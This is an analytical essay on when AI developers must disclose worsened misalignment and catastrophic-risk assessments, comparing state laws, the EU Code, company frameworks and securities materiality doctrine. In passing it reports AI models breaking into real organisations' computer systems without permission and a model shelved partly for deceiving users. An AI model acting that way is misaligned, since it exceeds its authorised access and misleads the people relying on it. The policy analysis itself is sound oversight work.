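*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes another duty with a fixed schedule, in Connecticut's S.B. 5. Large frontier developers must prepare quarterly reports summarising staff's anonymous internal warnings of catastrophic risk. The reports go to the company's officers and directors, so they may inform the people who decide on disclosure but not anyone outside the company.

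From 2028, Illinois will also require an annual audit by an independent third party with no financial ties to the developer. The auditor will check whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it.

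The auditor checks compliance and does not have to decide whether "very low" was the right rating. But the auditor is allowed to see all the unredacted material reasonably needed for the audit, and the same section bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who compared a published assessment with later internal ones might well notice that a safeguard described as active had been off, but by then the developer could have known for most of a year.

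Anthropic's own reporting schedule is more useful to the public. Section 3.1 of its policy, version 3.4, calls for a risk report every three to six months. The coverage date can be up to 30 days before publication, and Anthropic used all 30 in August. Each report must cover every publicly deployed model and any internal model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. It must also cover other internal models that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models in an earlier risk report.

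Under this schedule, the public might wait about seven months to learn of a change in Anthropic's assessment. If staff revise their view the day after a coverage date, they may leave the change out of the report that appears 30 days later, and the next report could come six months after that. At the fastest reporting pace the policy describes, the wait would be about four months.

The policy also lets Anthropic wait until the next scheduled report to disclose most news about safeguards. Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with its published descriptions or to report noteworthy deviations, "generally via subsequent Risk Reports". The public learned about the contractor filters from one of these reports. If an internal complaint reveals a breach of the policy that involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly tell its board and "may" tell the public.

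### A changed judgement about risk

Measure 7.6 of the European Code comes closest to a duty to disclose a revised assessment. A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for treating the model's systemic risks as acceptable has been "materially undermined". This applies even if nobody has been harmed. The Code's examples include serious incidents or near misses involving the same model or a similar one, material changes in how people use the model, and developments that make earlier tests less valid.

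Measure 1.2 in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a developer updating its Model Report to repeat the full risk assessment, though it can keep the parts that still hold. If the developer no longer finds the risks acceptable, it must add safeguards and reassess. Under the Code, it has a reasonable time to finish the update and then five business days to give it to the AI Office. For its most capable models on the market, a developer must also update the Model Report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

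The AI Office sees the full report, but the public gets a summary only to the extent that publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A developer could therefore comply fully with Measure 7.6 while its customers were still reading the old assessment.

The trigger in Measure 7.6 depends on the developer's justification, not its rating, and one can change without the other. A company might move a model from "very low" to "low", still consider the risk comfortably acceptable for much the same reasons as before, and argue that the measure did not apply. Anthropic had some basis for this argument in August because it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", although the cybersecurity incidents resemble one of the Code's examples.

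Conversely, the justification for a rating can fail even when the rating doesn't change, as in METR's May review of the risk from automated research. If that risk counts as one of the model's systemic risks, METR's objections gave Anthropic reason to revisit its Model Report, even though METR agreed with the rating. The missing contractor filters are a clearer case, because Anthropic had relied on filters as a main protection against biological weapons.

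Anthropic's policy has its own provision for news between risk reports. It requires an off-cycle update when Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also requires one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than all of those models. The condition for an internal model amounts to this:

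risk from the internal model ≫ highest risk from any model already analysed

A worse assessment of a model that Anthropic has already analysed does not meet this condition, because a model cannot pose a greater risk than itself. Such a change can even make an update less likely. In the earlier invented example, a developer discovered that its monitor was faulty and raised its risk estimate for its released model from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. The developer might also have an internal model that does not depend on that monitor, with an estimated risk of 1 in 2,500. Before the discovery, the internal model seemed four times as risky as the released one, so the developer might have owed the public an update. After the discovery, it seems slightly less risky than the released one, so no update is due on either model. The public would hear about both in the next risk report.

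This reading assumes the comparison uses the company's latest view of the older model. If the comparison used the published rating instead, the bad news would not raise the threshold, but it would not trigger an update either. Anthropic may still choose to publish early, as it did with the cybersecurity incidents.

In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said it aimed to inform appropriate government authorities if it judged that a model had reached one of its critical capability levels and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It set no deadline and did not promise to tell the public. A model that became more worrying without reaching a critical level would not trigger disclosure under this policy.

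The state laws have no equivalent of Measure 7.6. New York and Illinois require a large developer to refile a "disclosure statement" when its information materially changes, but that statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. New York could expand its reporting requirements without passing another law. Section 1429 of the RAISE Act lets the new AI office consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, and a duty to report worsened assessments seems to fit.

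### Proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three federal proposals that were pending early that month. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the release would again be the trigger. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators might see an assessment change while staff were still arguing about it, without waiting for the company to file anything. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on the new regulator and its evaluations, and sets no binding federal safety standards.

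### How the existing rules handle the six cases

The table applies each rule to the six cases from 2026, assuming all the state laws were already in force. A rule "catches" a case if it would require the developer to tell the listed recipient, even in confidence.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Cases it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State transparency reports | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Before or at release | The public | Published | Changed argument (Mythos Preview), though only the new assessment |
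| State framework rules | Material modification of the framework | 30 days | The public | Published with a justification | None of the six; catches a redefined scale |
| State incident rules | Critical safety incident | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | State agencies; in an emergency, a suitable authority | Confidential; combined yearly figures | None |
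| State internal-use summaries | Calendar | Every three months, or another schedule | State agencies | Confidential | Unreleased model (Model 2); the moved rating, as far as it concerns internal use; the shelved model, if staff used it |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Calendar | Yearly; publication within 30 days of receipt | The public and the state | Published with redactions | Possibly the earlier statement that proved wrong |
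| EU Code, new Model Report | Placing a model on the market | Before release | AI Office | Summary, where necessary | Changed argument |
| EU Code, updated Model Report | Justification for acceptable risk "materially undermined" | A reasonable time, then five business days | AI Office | Summary, where necessary | Earlier statement that proved wrong; arguably the moved rating and the fall in confidence |
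| EU Code, serious incidents | Serious harm, disruption or cybersecurity breach | Two to 15 days, depending on the incident | AI Office | No automatic publication | None directly; possibly the break-ins behind the moved rating |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Calendar | Every three to six months | The public | Published with redactions | All five Anthropic cases, but up to about seven months late |
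| Anthropic's off-cycle updates | Release of a significantly more capable model, or an internal model with significantly greater risks | At release, or 30 days after the determination | The public | Published | Changed argument; an unreleased model only if the increase in risk is significant |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Major deployment | With the deployment | The public | Published | A changed argument, if it comes with a release |
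| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Critical capability level with unmitigated, material public risk | None | Government authorities | No promise to publish | None |

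## Materiality: how likely and how grave a risk must be

The rules that come closest to covering a changed assessment rely on the word "material". Under the European Code, a developer's justification must be "materially undermined", and under the US state laws, a deceptive model must show "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Neither phrase specifies how large the change must be. US courts have spent decades defining "material" for investors, and have had to apply it to events that might never happen and to evidence that proves very little.

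### Important to a reasonable investor

In 1969 National Industries, which owned 34% of TSC Industries, arranged to take over the rest of TSC's business. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a proxy statement, a document that explains a proposal before a vote. A shareholder sued, claiming that the statement left out important facts. A federal appeals court agreed, and counted a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

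The Supreme Court found this standard too low in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). It required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the missing fact important in deciding how to vote. A fact meets this test if it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available, even if it would not have changed anyone's vote. The Court feared that under a lower standard, managers worried about lawsuits would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

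Under the "total mix" standard, whether a fact is material depends on what people already know, so the same fact can be material at one time and not at another. TSC's shareholders already knew that National had nominated half the directors, so the Court would not say that one of those directors chairing the board was obviously important.

Part of the dispute was over the phrase "substantial premium". An investment bank had called the deal fair partly because shareholders would get such a premium over the market price, and the proxy statement repeated the phrase. It did not mention that the bank valued one part of the payment at about $3.50 a unit when the market price was $5.25. With the bank's figure, the premium on TSC's ordinary shares fell from 22% to 2%. The companies replied that TSC's share price had already risen because of the deal, and that the premium over the earlier price was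 14%. The Court would not rule that 14% was too little to be "substantial". Shareholders could at least calculate a premium from the market prices in the proxy statement, whereas someone who reads that a risk is "very low" has no figures to check it against.

### Events that may never happen

Between 1976 and 1978, executives of Basic Incorporated talked to another manufacturer, Combustion Engineering, about a merger. Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating or knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. It then accepted an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued, and Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure.

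The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this cut-off in *Basic v Levinson* (1988). It extended the TSC standard to Rule 10b-5 and, for uncertain events, added a test from an earlier appeals case, which weighs the probability of the event against how much it would matter to the company. Being bought is the most important event possible for a small company, "to wit, its death", so talks about it can become material earlier than talks about a lesser deal, even though most such talks may fail. A court can judge the probability from what senior people did, such as passing board resolutions or instructing bankers.

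Basic's supporters had argued that news of tentative talks would mislead investors. The Court replied, quoting another judge, that this argument "assumes that investors are nitwits". An AI developer could make the same argument about a provisional risk estimate, and the same answer would apply. The Court accepted that a company may have good reasons for secrecy, but held that these affect whether and when it must disclose the information and do not make the information less important.

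Under the opinion, silence is misleading only if the company has a duty to disclose, so a material fact may lawfully stay private. The Court also limited its decision to mergers and left open how to treat other uncertain information, such as earnings forecasts. Applying its test to catastrophic risk from AI is an analogy, and a weaker one when the harm is very large.

### A handful of reports

The closest precedent for misalignment evidence is the case of Matrixx Initiatives, which sold Zicam, a cold remedy containing zinc gluconate, as a nasal spray and gel. In December 1999 a doctor told the company of at least one customer who had lost the sense of smell after using Zicam. In September 2002 the company's head of research discussed another patient with a university researcher, who a year later prepared a presentation on ten cases with two colleagues, according to Simpson Thacher. A law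 journal note, *Matrixx v. Siracusano*, puts the total at 12 to 23 reports from 1999 to 2003, a period in which the company sold millions of Zicam products.

Matrixx did not disclose the reports. The New York Times reported that in 2003 the company said it was "poised for growth", when Zicam made up about 70% of its sales by the plaintiffs' calculation. Matrixx forecast that revenue would rise by 50%, later raised the forecast to 80%, and said that the safety of zinc gluconate was well established. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Determines Materiality Standard Adverse Event Reports* says the shares fell from $13.05 to $9.94 in a day after a television programme reported the link in February 2004. Investors then sued the company.

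Matrixx argued that the reports could not be material because they were not statistically significant. A result is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce it. Colds themselves can damage the sense of smell, so among millions of people with colds, a few would lose it whatever they took. The trial court accepted the argument and dismissed the case. An appeals court reversed the dismissal, and in March 2011 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the investors (Congressional Research Service, *Duty to Disclose to Shareholders*, 2011).

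The Court reasoned that medical researchers, and sometimes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so a reasonable investor might too. Such evidence includes the timing of the harm, its consistency across sources and a plausible biological mechanism, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Noses the Door Open a Bit Wider for Plaintiffs*. But the mere existence of side-effect reports is not enough. Reichertz's *A MATRIXX Revolution, Part II* notes that the FDA logged nearly 500,000 of them in 2009. There must be "something more", which can come from the reports' "source, content, and context".

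There was much more to the Zicam reports. Three medical experts had told Matrixx about more than ten patients, according to Gibson Dunn (2011). The official summary of the decision, reproduced in the Wisconsin Law Journal (2011), adds that Matrixx had evidence of a biological link, had done no studies to disprove it, and was forecasting rapid growth while its leading product was at risk.

The Court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could go ahead, and assumed for that purpose that the investors' claims were true. Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* argues for reading its remarks on causation narrowly, because the opinion blurs the difference between statistical significance and proof of cause. That seems right, since an investor may reasonably want to hear of a suspicion long before anyone can show that it is correct. The FDA warned consumers off the products in 2009, and Matrixx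 recalled them. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* emphasises that even if the reports were material, Matrixx had to disclose them only because it had made statements about Zicam.

Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents fit this pattern. A significance test would be of little use because there were only a few incidents and nobody knows how many such break-ins to expect from a well-aligned model. But the evidence came from the company's own records and showed models entering real computer systems without permission, and the company had rated the risk from misalignment "very low". By contrast, a search of hundreds of millions of transcripts will turn up many odd but meaningless remarks, which resemble the FDA's half a million reports.

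### Percentages as a first step

Accountants have long used a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% in a company's accounts is immaterial. In the 1990s some companies exploited this rule. Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, complained that they "intentionally record errors within a defined percentage ceiling" and then excuse them as too small to matter, according to FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*.

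The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) gives an example in which errors inflate a company's net income by 4%. The staff wrote that managers may use 5% as a first step but cannot rely on it alone. A smaller error could be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a missed forecast, conceals an unlawful transaction or affects compliance with a regulation. Managers must also consider errors both individually and together. The bulletin gives the staff's view and is not a binding rule, but experts in Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) judged that it had fared well after 25 years.

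For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to turning a loss into a profit is probably a small change that takes a model across a threshold in the developer's safety framework. If crossing the threshold triggers a requirement for stronger safeguards, a slight rise in a test score could matter more than a large rise that crosses no threshold.

### The six cases from 2026

These tests depend on who must find the information important. Here we assume a reader who is deciding how far to rely on a developer's models, and we set aside whether the law should focus on investors or the wider public.

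OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would be material to almost any such reader. The model had no published rating, but the TSC standard does not require one. Cancelling a planned release is also the kind of act by senior people that *Basic* treats as evidence of how seriously a company takes a possibility.

Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" is not clearly material, because the company had disclosed the main incidents 15 days earlier. The new rating added the company's view of what those incidents meant. Anthropic had far more evidence than anyone else, so its view probably altered the total mix of information, though a lawyer could point out that the company thought its arguments still supported "very low". There is a stronger case that the break-ins themselves were material.

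Anthropic's rating for Claude Mythos Preview hardly changed, but the argument behind it did. In February Anthropic had relied partly on its model's lack of skill, and a customer who had trusted that argument would want to know that it no longer held for the new model. Anthropic's correction, published three days later, about how much of a monitoring system its staff had tested was probably too minor to be material alone. Under the SEC staff's approach, the company would also have to assess it together with the other weaknesses it had found.

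The missing filters on the contractor platforms resemble Zicam in one respect, since Anthropic had cited filters as a main protection while some were off. The discovery was probably material even after the fix, because it was relevant to how much to trust the company's other safeguards.

Anthropic's falling confidence about automated research exposes a weakness in the accounting approach. A footnote in the SEC staff's bulletin quotes an accounting standard under which the less precisely something can be measured, the larger an error can be before it is material. This makes sense for estimating the cost of a lawsuit, but applied to AI it would mean that a developer whose tests had stopped working could let the error in its estimate grow larger before telling anyone.

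A loss of precision can itself raise the risk. Suppose a developer's tests convince its staff that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. The tests then saturate, and the staff now think there is a 90% chance that the old figure is right and a 10% chance that the true figure is 1 in 100:

0.9 × 1/10,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 ≈ 1/900

The staff's most likely figure is unchanged, but the overall probability has risen about elevenfold. (These numbers are invented.)

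Model 2, the unreleased model that Anthropic's staff were using heavily, is the hardest case to judge because its test scores gave mixed evidence of how much stronger it was. A reasonable reader's concern would also depend on how much of the risk comes from use inside the company, and Anthropic's assessment suggests that a good deal of it does.

### What a word leaves out

When a developer rates risk in words, readers can miss a large change or mistake a small one for a large one. Suppose a developer privately uses "very low" for any risk under 1 in 1,000. If its estimate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000, the estimated risk is 50 times as high, but the published rating stays the same. If the estimate rises from 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 900, the rating changes even though the estimated risk has risen by less than a quarter.

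Readers can weigh probability against magnitude only if the developer discloses both. The developer would have to specify the harm, the period, the models and uses covered, and the safeguards it assumes are working, and then give a probability or a range. When it changes its method, it would also have to recalculate its previous estimate using the new method, so that readers could distinguish a change in risk from a change in method.

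Anthropic has published part of this, by giving priority to scenarios that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe from, say, 2% to 3%. If "very low" meant a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a scenario, the models' contribution to the risk of catastrophe would be:

1/1,000 × (3% − 2%) = 1/100,000

If "low" meant 1 in 100, the contribution would be 1 in 10,000. A reader could then compare the two ratings and object to the figures.

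Developers can give a range if they object that such numbers would look more precise than they are. Anthropic's 400-fold range for the risk from new biological weapons showed how much its estimates varied, which a word like "low" would have hidden.

### When the possible harm is enormous

Multiplying a small probability by a large harm can give a large number. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, a rise in its probability from one in a million to two in a million adds:

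8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

An accident that killed 8,000 people would clearly be material, but if expected deaths count the same as actual ones, almost every revision would be material too. Even 50 expected deaths, the number in the state laws' definition of a catastrophe, correspond to a rise of only 1 in 160 million in the probability of extinction, and no developer can measure its models' risk anywhere near that precisely. A developer that applied this standard literally would publish an update after nearly every test, producing the avalanche of trivial information that the Supreme Court warned about in 1976.

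The law does not require multiplying probability by magnitude. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)* summarises the test that way, but the opinion calls it a "balancing". The Court had already rejected the word "might" in *TSC* because it suggested "mere possibility, however unlikely". *Basic* also mentions, without disapproval, earlier cases in which courts found "mere overtures" and an unanswered offer to negotiate immaterial. Even the possibility that a company would cease to exist was not material at every probability. The courts have never specified the minimum probability, so somebody would have to choose one for AI.

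A regulator could set a probability floor and ignore anything below, say, 1 in 100,000 a year. This would screen out changes too small to measure. It would also let a developer ignore a risk of up to 80,000 expected deaths a year, if the disaster would kill everyone, which is hard to defend if the estimate is reliable. A developer could also avoid disclosure by dividing one risk into many. Twenty separate paths to the same disaster, each with a probability of 1 in 200,000, together come to about 1 in 10,000, so the floor would have to apply to the total.

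Alternatively, the regulator could require a minimum relative change, such as a doubling. This suits the way people compare risks, but a developer would have to disclose a rise from one in a million to two in a million but not a rise from 10% to 15%. The regulator would also have to measure the change from the last published figure. Otherwise a developer could raise its estimate by half five times in a row, until it was more than seven times as high, without triggering disclosure under this rule.

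The table compares these rules and a combined rule under which a developer must disclose a change if the new estimate is above the floor and has either doubled or risen by at least one percentage point. All figures are annual probabilities of a disaster that would kill 8 billion people.

| Revision | Added expected deaths | Floor of 1 in 100,000 | Doubling | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 2 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | No | Disclose | No |
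| 1 in 1,000 to 1.001 in 1,000 | 8,000 | Disclose | No | No |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 3.2 million | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |
| 10% to 15% | 400 million | Disclose | No | Disclose |

The combined rule gives sensible results here, but it depends on reliable estimates. When a developer's own estimates differ by a factor of 400, a doubling may mean only that different staff answered this time. The developer also produces the estimate, so it could choose a figure just below the limit, much as companies once did with the 5% rule.

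The regulator could instead require disclosure when a revision would affect someone's decision. A hospital might stop letting a model change patient records unsupervised, a government might ask for more tests, or the developer's own board might restrict the model inside the company. This test works without numbers, and it covers falling confidence and failed safeguards as easily as a changed rating. It should not require proof that the decision would have changed, because the TSC standard does not require proof that a shareholder would have voted differently.

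A test based on whether the news would change someone's decision is limited by what people are able to decide. If no regulator has the power to act and customers have no alternative supplier, even terrible news might change no decision. The developer may also not know what its customers would do, but it does know how its own staff reacted, which is the most useful evidence. If executives delay a release, add a safeguard or take away a model's access because of what they have learned, they can hardly say that nobody else would have found it important. Executives who know this may put off the safeguard to avoid the announcement, so the rule would also need to cover changes that ought to have led to action.

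### An open standard or a fixed list

A legislature could set an open standard and leave developers to decide what is material, or it could list the events they must report. The Supreme Court chose an open standard in both *Basic* and *Matrixx*, reasoning that any rule that makes one fact decisive will cover too much or too little. In *Matrixx*, a rule based on statistical significance would have let the company withhold doctors' reports that its main product might be harming people. An open standard also gives companies no fixed threshold to stay just under. It can cover kinds of evidence that did not exist when the legislature wrote it, which is an advantage when models and tests change every few months.

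But the developer is the first to apply the standard, usually in private and often with good reasons to prefer to call a change immaterial. Open standards can be gamed too. Companies that found accounting errors well above 5% have often argued that the errors were still immaterial, for example because profits were unusually low that year, and the SEC has tended to defer to them. Even an honest developer may find the standard hard to apply. Faegre Drinker's *Matrixx Catches a Cold Linking FDA and SEC Obligations* presents the case for a bright line after Matrixx, which is that companies must make these fact-heavy judgements under tight disclosure deadlines. Anthropic's senior staff disagreed over whether to raise one rating, and might well have disagreed over whether the change was material too.

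A fixed list, like most of Form 8-K, requires staff only to recognise that an event has happened. A list for AI might include a changed rating, the failure of a safeguard named in the last assessment, wide internal use of a model more capable than any yet assessed, and the cancellation of a release on safety grounds. It might also include the withdrawal of an argument or test the developer had relied on. Staff could apply most of the list in a day, and the list would cover all six cases.

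The list covers these events partly because they had already happened. A list written in 2025 might well have left out contractor platforms and models that misclassify real systems as simulated and break into them. Developers could also adapt to the list by naming fewer safeguards in their assessments or using a single rating so broad that it never changes. Some listed events would be trivial, such as a ten-minute filter failure on an unused server. The regulator could exclude these by setting a minimum duration or number of users, but developers could then aim to stay just below the minimum.

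The SEC staff's treatment of the 5% rule suggests a way to combine the two. A developer would have to treat a listed event as material unless it could show otherwise, and would still have to decide whether unlisted events were material. To make that second duty enforceable, the developer would need to record its reasons at the time whenever it decided that a significant revision was immaterial. An explanation written after an accident, or after a year without one, will be influenced by the outcome.

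## Material to whom: investors, governments or the public

Imagine a company worth $1 trillion with a 0.1% chance each year of an accident that would wipe out its shares and kill a million people. Its staff find a flaw in a safeguard and raise their estimate to 0.5%. The expected yearly loss to shareholders rises by:

(0.5% − 0.1%) × $1 trillion = $4 billion

This is 0.4% of the company's value, and many share prices move by more than that on an ordinary day. Expected deaths rise from 1,000 to 5,000 a year.

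A shareholder might still want to know that the chance of losing everything is five times as high, and the Supreme Court's balancing test in *Basic* could support that view. But the company's lawyers could argue that a 0.4% change would not matter to a reasonable investor, an argument that would be much harder to make about the people who might die.

### Why a grave risk can be a small one for shareholders

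Shareholders have limited liability, so they cannot lose more than their shares are worth, however much harm the company does. If the accident would kill 10 million people, expected deaths rise by 40,000 a year instead of 4,000, but the expected loss to shareholders still rises by $4 billion.

Shareholders may also profit from whatever raised the risk. Suppose the probability rose because the company started using a stronger model, which added 2% to the company's value. Shareholders would gain $20 billion from the model and lose $4 billion from the extra risk, a net gain of $16 billion. People outside the company would face the same 4,000 extra expected deaths without a share of the profit.

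Whether an accident that would not destroy the company is material also depends on the company's size. A $5 billion loss is half the value of a $10 billion company but only 0.5% of a $1 trillion one. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) calls this problem "too big to disclose", because the largest firms can lawfully omit matters that are significant in absolute terms. Even a ransomware attack may not be material at a large enough company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC*.

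A safety judgement can still matter to investors when it affects the business. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The delay was six weeks, and Amodei said it could be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January (CyberScoop, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Investors would want to know about a delayed product even if they gave no thought to catastrophe, but a developer that became equally worried and released its model anyway would have no delay to announce.

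### The case for starting with investors

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) argues that public oversight of AI should begin with securities law. The forms, deadlines and penalties already exist, and courts and company boards understand them. A new AI regulator would need years to build anything comparable.

One proposal would add an item to Form 8-K for material AI incidents, modelled on the SEC's 2023 rule for cyberattacks. A company would file under it when, for example, a model misprices loans, an outage interrupts a service, or the company suddenly loses access to another firm's model that its product needs. The annual report would include a standing section on how the company uses AI, how it tests and monitors its systems, which managers and directors are responsible, and which suppliers it depends on. The SEC would also publish guidance on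 what counts as material and prosecute misleading claims about AI.

To see what companies were already disclosing, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025. Most concerned business deals and financial results, and safety rarely featured. They used a language model to classify the tone of the filings with enough text, and 4,952 were marked positive, 1,367 negative and 1,121 neutral. Amazon made only 14 of the filings and Microsoft 10. A very large company can go a long time without an AI event big enough to need its own filing, which is one reason for wanting an annual section as well.

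Their proposal would also cover more private companies. Until 2012, a US company generally had to start public reporting once it had 500 shareholders of record. Congress then raised the threshold to 2,000, or 500 who are not "accredited" (broadly, wealthy or high-earning) investors, and excluded employees paid in shares from the count. A fund that pools many people's money can count as a single shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count the people who invest through such funds, narrow the employee exclusion, and require a company to register before it raised more than, say, $1 billion under the main exemption for private sales. Anthropic has since gone public by choice, but OpenAI has not.

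The proposal's most distinctive feature is its focus on consequences over capabilities. A company would have to file about a change to a model only if the change meaningfully affected operations, customers, legal compliance or financial results. This is an advantage because a company can establish that its service failed fairly quickly, while people can argue indefinitely about what a model could do.

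A test based on effects on the business is a poor fit for misalignment assessments, which exist to identify danger before there are consequences. A faulty monitor that no model had yet exploited would have had no such effect. Strauss and colleagues do include "impactful changes to safety guardrails" among possible material incidents, which might cover Anthropic's missing filters on contractor platforms. But Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, say that stories of a runaway superintelligence do not belong in corporate filings, and that market competition, "not rogue models", drives the risks that companies should disclose. This distinction is hard to maintain after the events of 2026, when commercial models broke into real organisations' computer systems and OpenAI cancelled a product partly because it deceived users.

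The SEC's investor advisory committee recommended clearer guidance for companies on AI, according to *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?* in the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts. The SEC has not adopted the recommendation. It has declined to write AI-specific disclosure rules and relies on the general materiality standard.

### Materiality for the people affected

Under impact materiality, a company must disclose serious risks to the people its activities affect, even if those risks will never cost the company anything. The extra 4,000 expected deaths in the example would therefore count in full. The European Union's sustainability reporting standards combine this with the investor's perspective, an approach called double materiality. They cover actual and potential impacts, good and bad, over the short, medium and long term.

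In December 2025 EU lawmakers agreed to limit this reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual turnover. An AI developer with a small staff could be exempt even if millions of people used its models. The standards cover ten topics, including climate change, workers and consumers, but none is specifically about AI. Companies report under them annually, so the standards define what matters to the public but don't trigger prompt disclosure of it.

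### What happened after 1,901 AI incidents

Supporters of investor materiality can reply that harm to the public eventually costs the company money, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, and so becomes material to investors. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preprint, *Whose Risks Count?*, by comparing AI incidents with securities filings.

The study covers 9,001 incidents from three public databases, dating from January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, a company had filed both before and after, so the researchers could check whether it had warned of that type of risk in advance and whether it did so in its next report.

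| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

The results depended heavily on the kind of harm. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system made an error, broke down or came under attack, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media, disinformation and concentration of power. Two incidents at Alphabet in November 2024 show this. Its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet's filings had warned of. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, a type of risk the filings did not mention before or afterwards.

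Among the 13 companies that had both kinds of incident, the share with an advance warning was still 52 percentage points higher for system failures than for harms to society, compared with 61 points in the whole sample. So the gap probably doesn't just reflect which companies had which incidents. Disclosure improved overall, as the share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in disclosures fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But for harms to society, that share was still 96% from 2024 onwards.

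Allmendinger and colleagues caution that the databases rely on press coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The sample excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The language models may have misread some documents, though the main model's results closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings. A single general warning could count as disclosure, so the true coverage is probably below half. The researchers also could not see what each incident cost the company, so they cannot tell whether an omitted risk was immaterial to investors or should have been disclosed. They do not treat the omissions as legal violations.

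A misalignment catastrophe is hard to classify because it would hurt the public at large, like the harms companies almost never disclose, but could also ruin the developer, like the most serious system failures. Anthropic's prospectus already warns of existential risks, so the company would probably count as having disclosed this type of risk.

Companies' behavior after an incident is more relevant to revised assessments. In the 845 cases where the company had already disclosed the risk, it left the warning unchanged in 45% and changed the wording without adding anything about that risk in 44%. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves. This suggests that once a company has warned of a general danger, readers will learn little from its filings about whether the danger has grown.

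SEC guidance might not fix this. Strauss and colleagues cite the agency's 2011 guidance on cybersecurity as a model for AI. But Allmendinger and colleagues discuss earlier research which found that companies' cybersecurity warnings predicted later breaches less well after that guidance, because companies began to include the warnings whether or not they were especially exposed.

Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that governments should either require companies to disclose impacts on the public or use penalties to make those impacts costly for them. Fines can work well for ordinary harms, but limited liability weakens them when the accident would bankrupt the company. The penalty would have to be large and apply before any accident, for concealing a higher risk. The maximum penalty in New York and Illinois is $3 million, or 0.0002% of Anthropic's value at its public offering.

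### A second prospectus

About 30% of Anthropic's 240,000-word prospectus describes risks, but it presents them as possible harms to Anthropic. Chakravorti proposes that the company also file a separate document for the public, a "Public Risk Statement" on the harm its products could do to everyone else.

He and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed by each and whether remedies exist. Its cases include a Polish doctor whose skills declined through relying on an algorithm and a Kenyan content moderator who had to label traumatic material. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions loss of skills. In a Public Risk Statement, the company would have to explain who checks its AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

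Anthropic is an unusually good candidate because, as a public benefit corporation, it must already report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) covers five goals, the first being to solve the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with comments from the trust that helps choose the company's directors. Chakravorti complains that the company's disclosures of this kind describe effort more than results.

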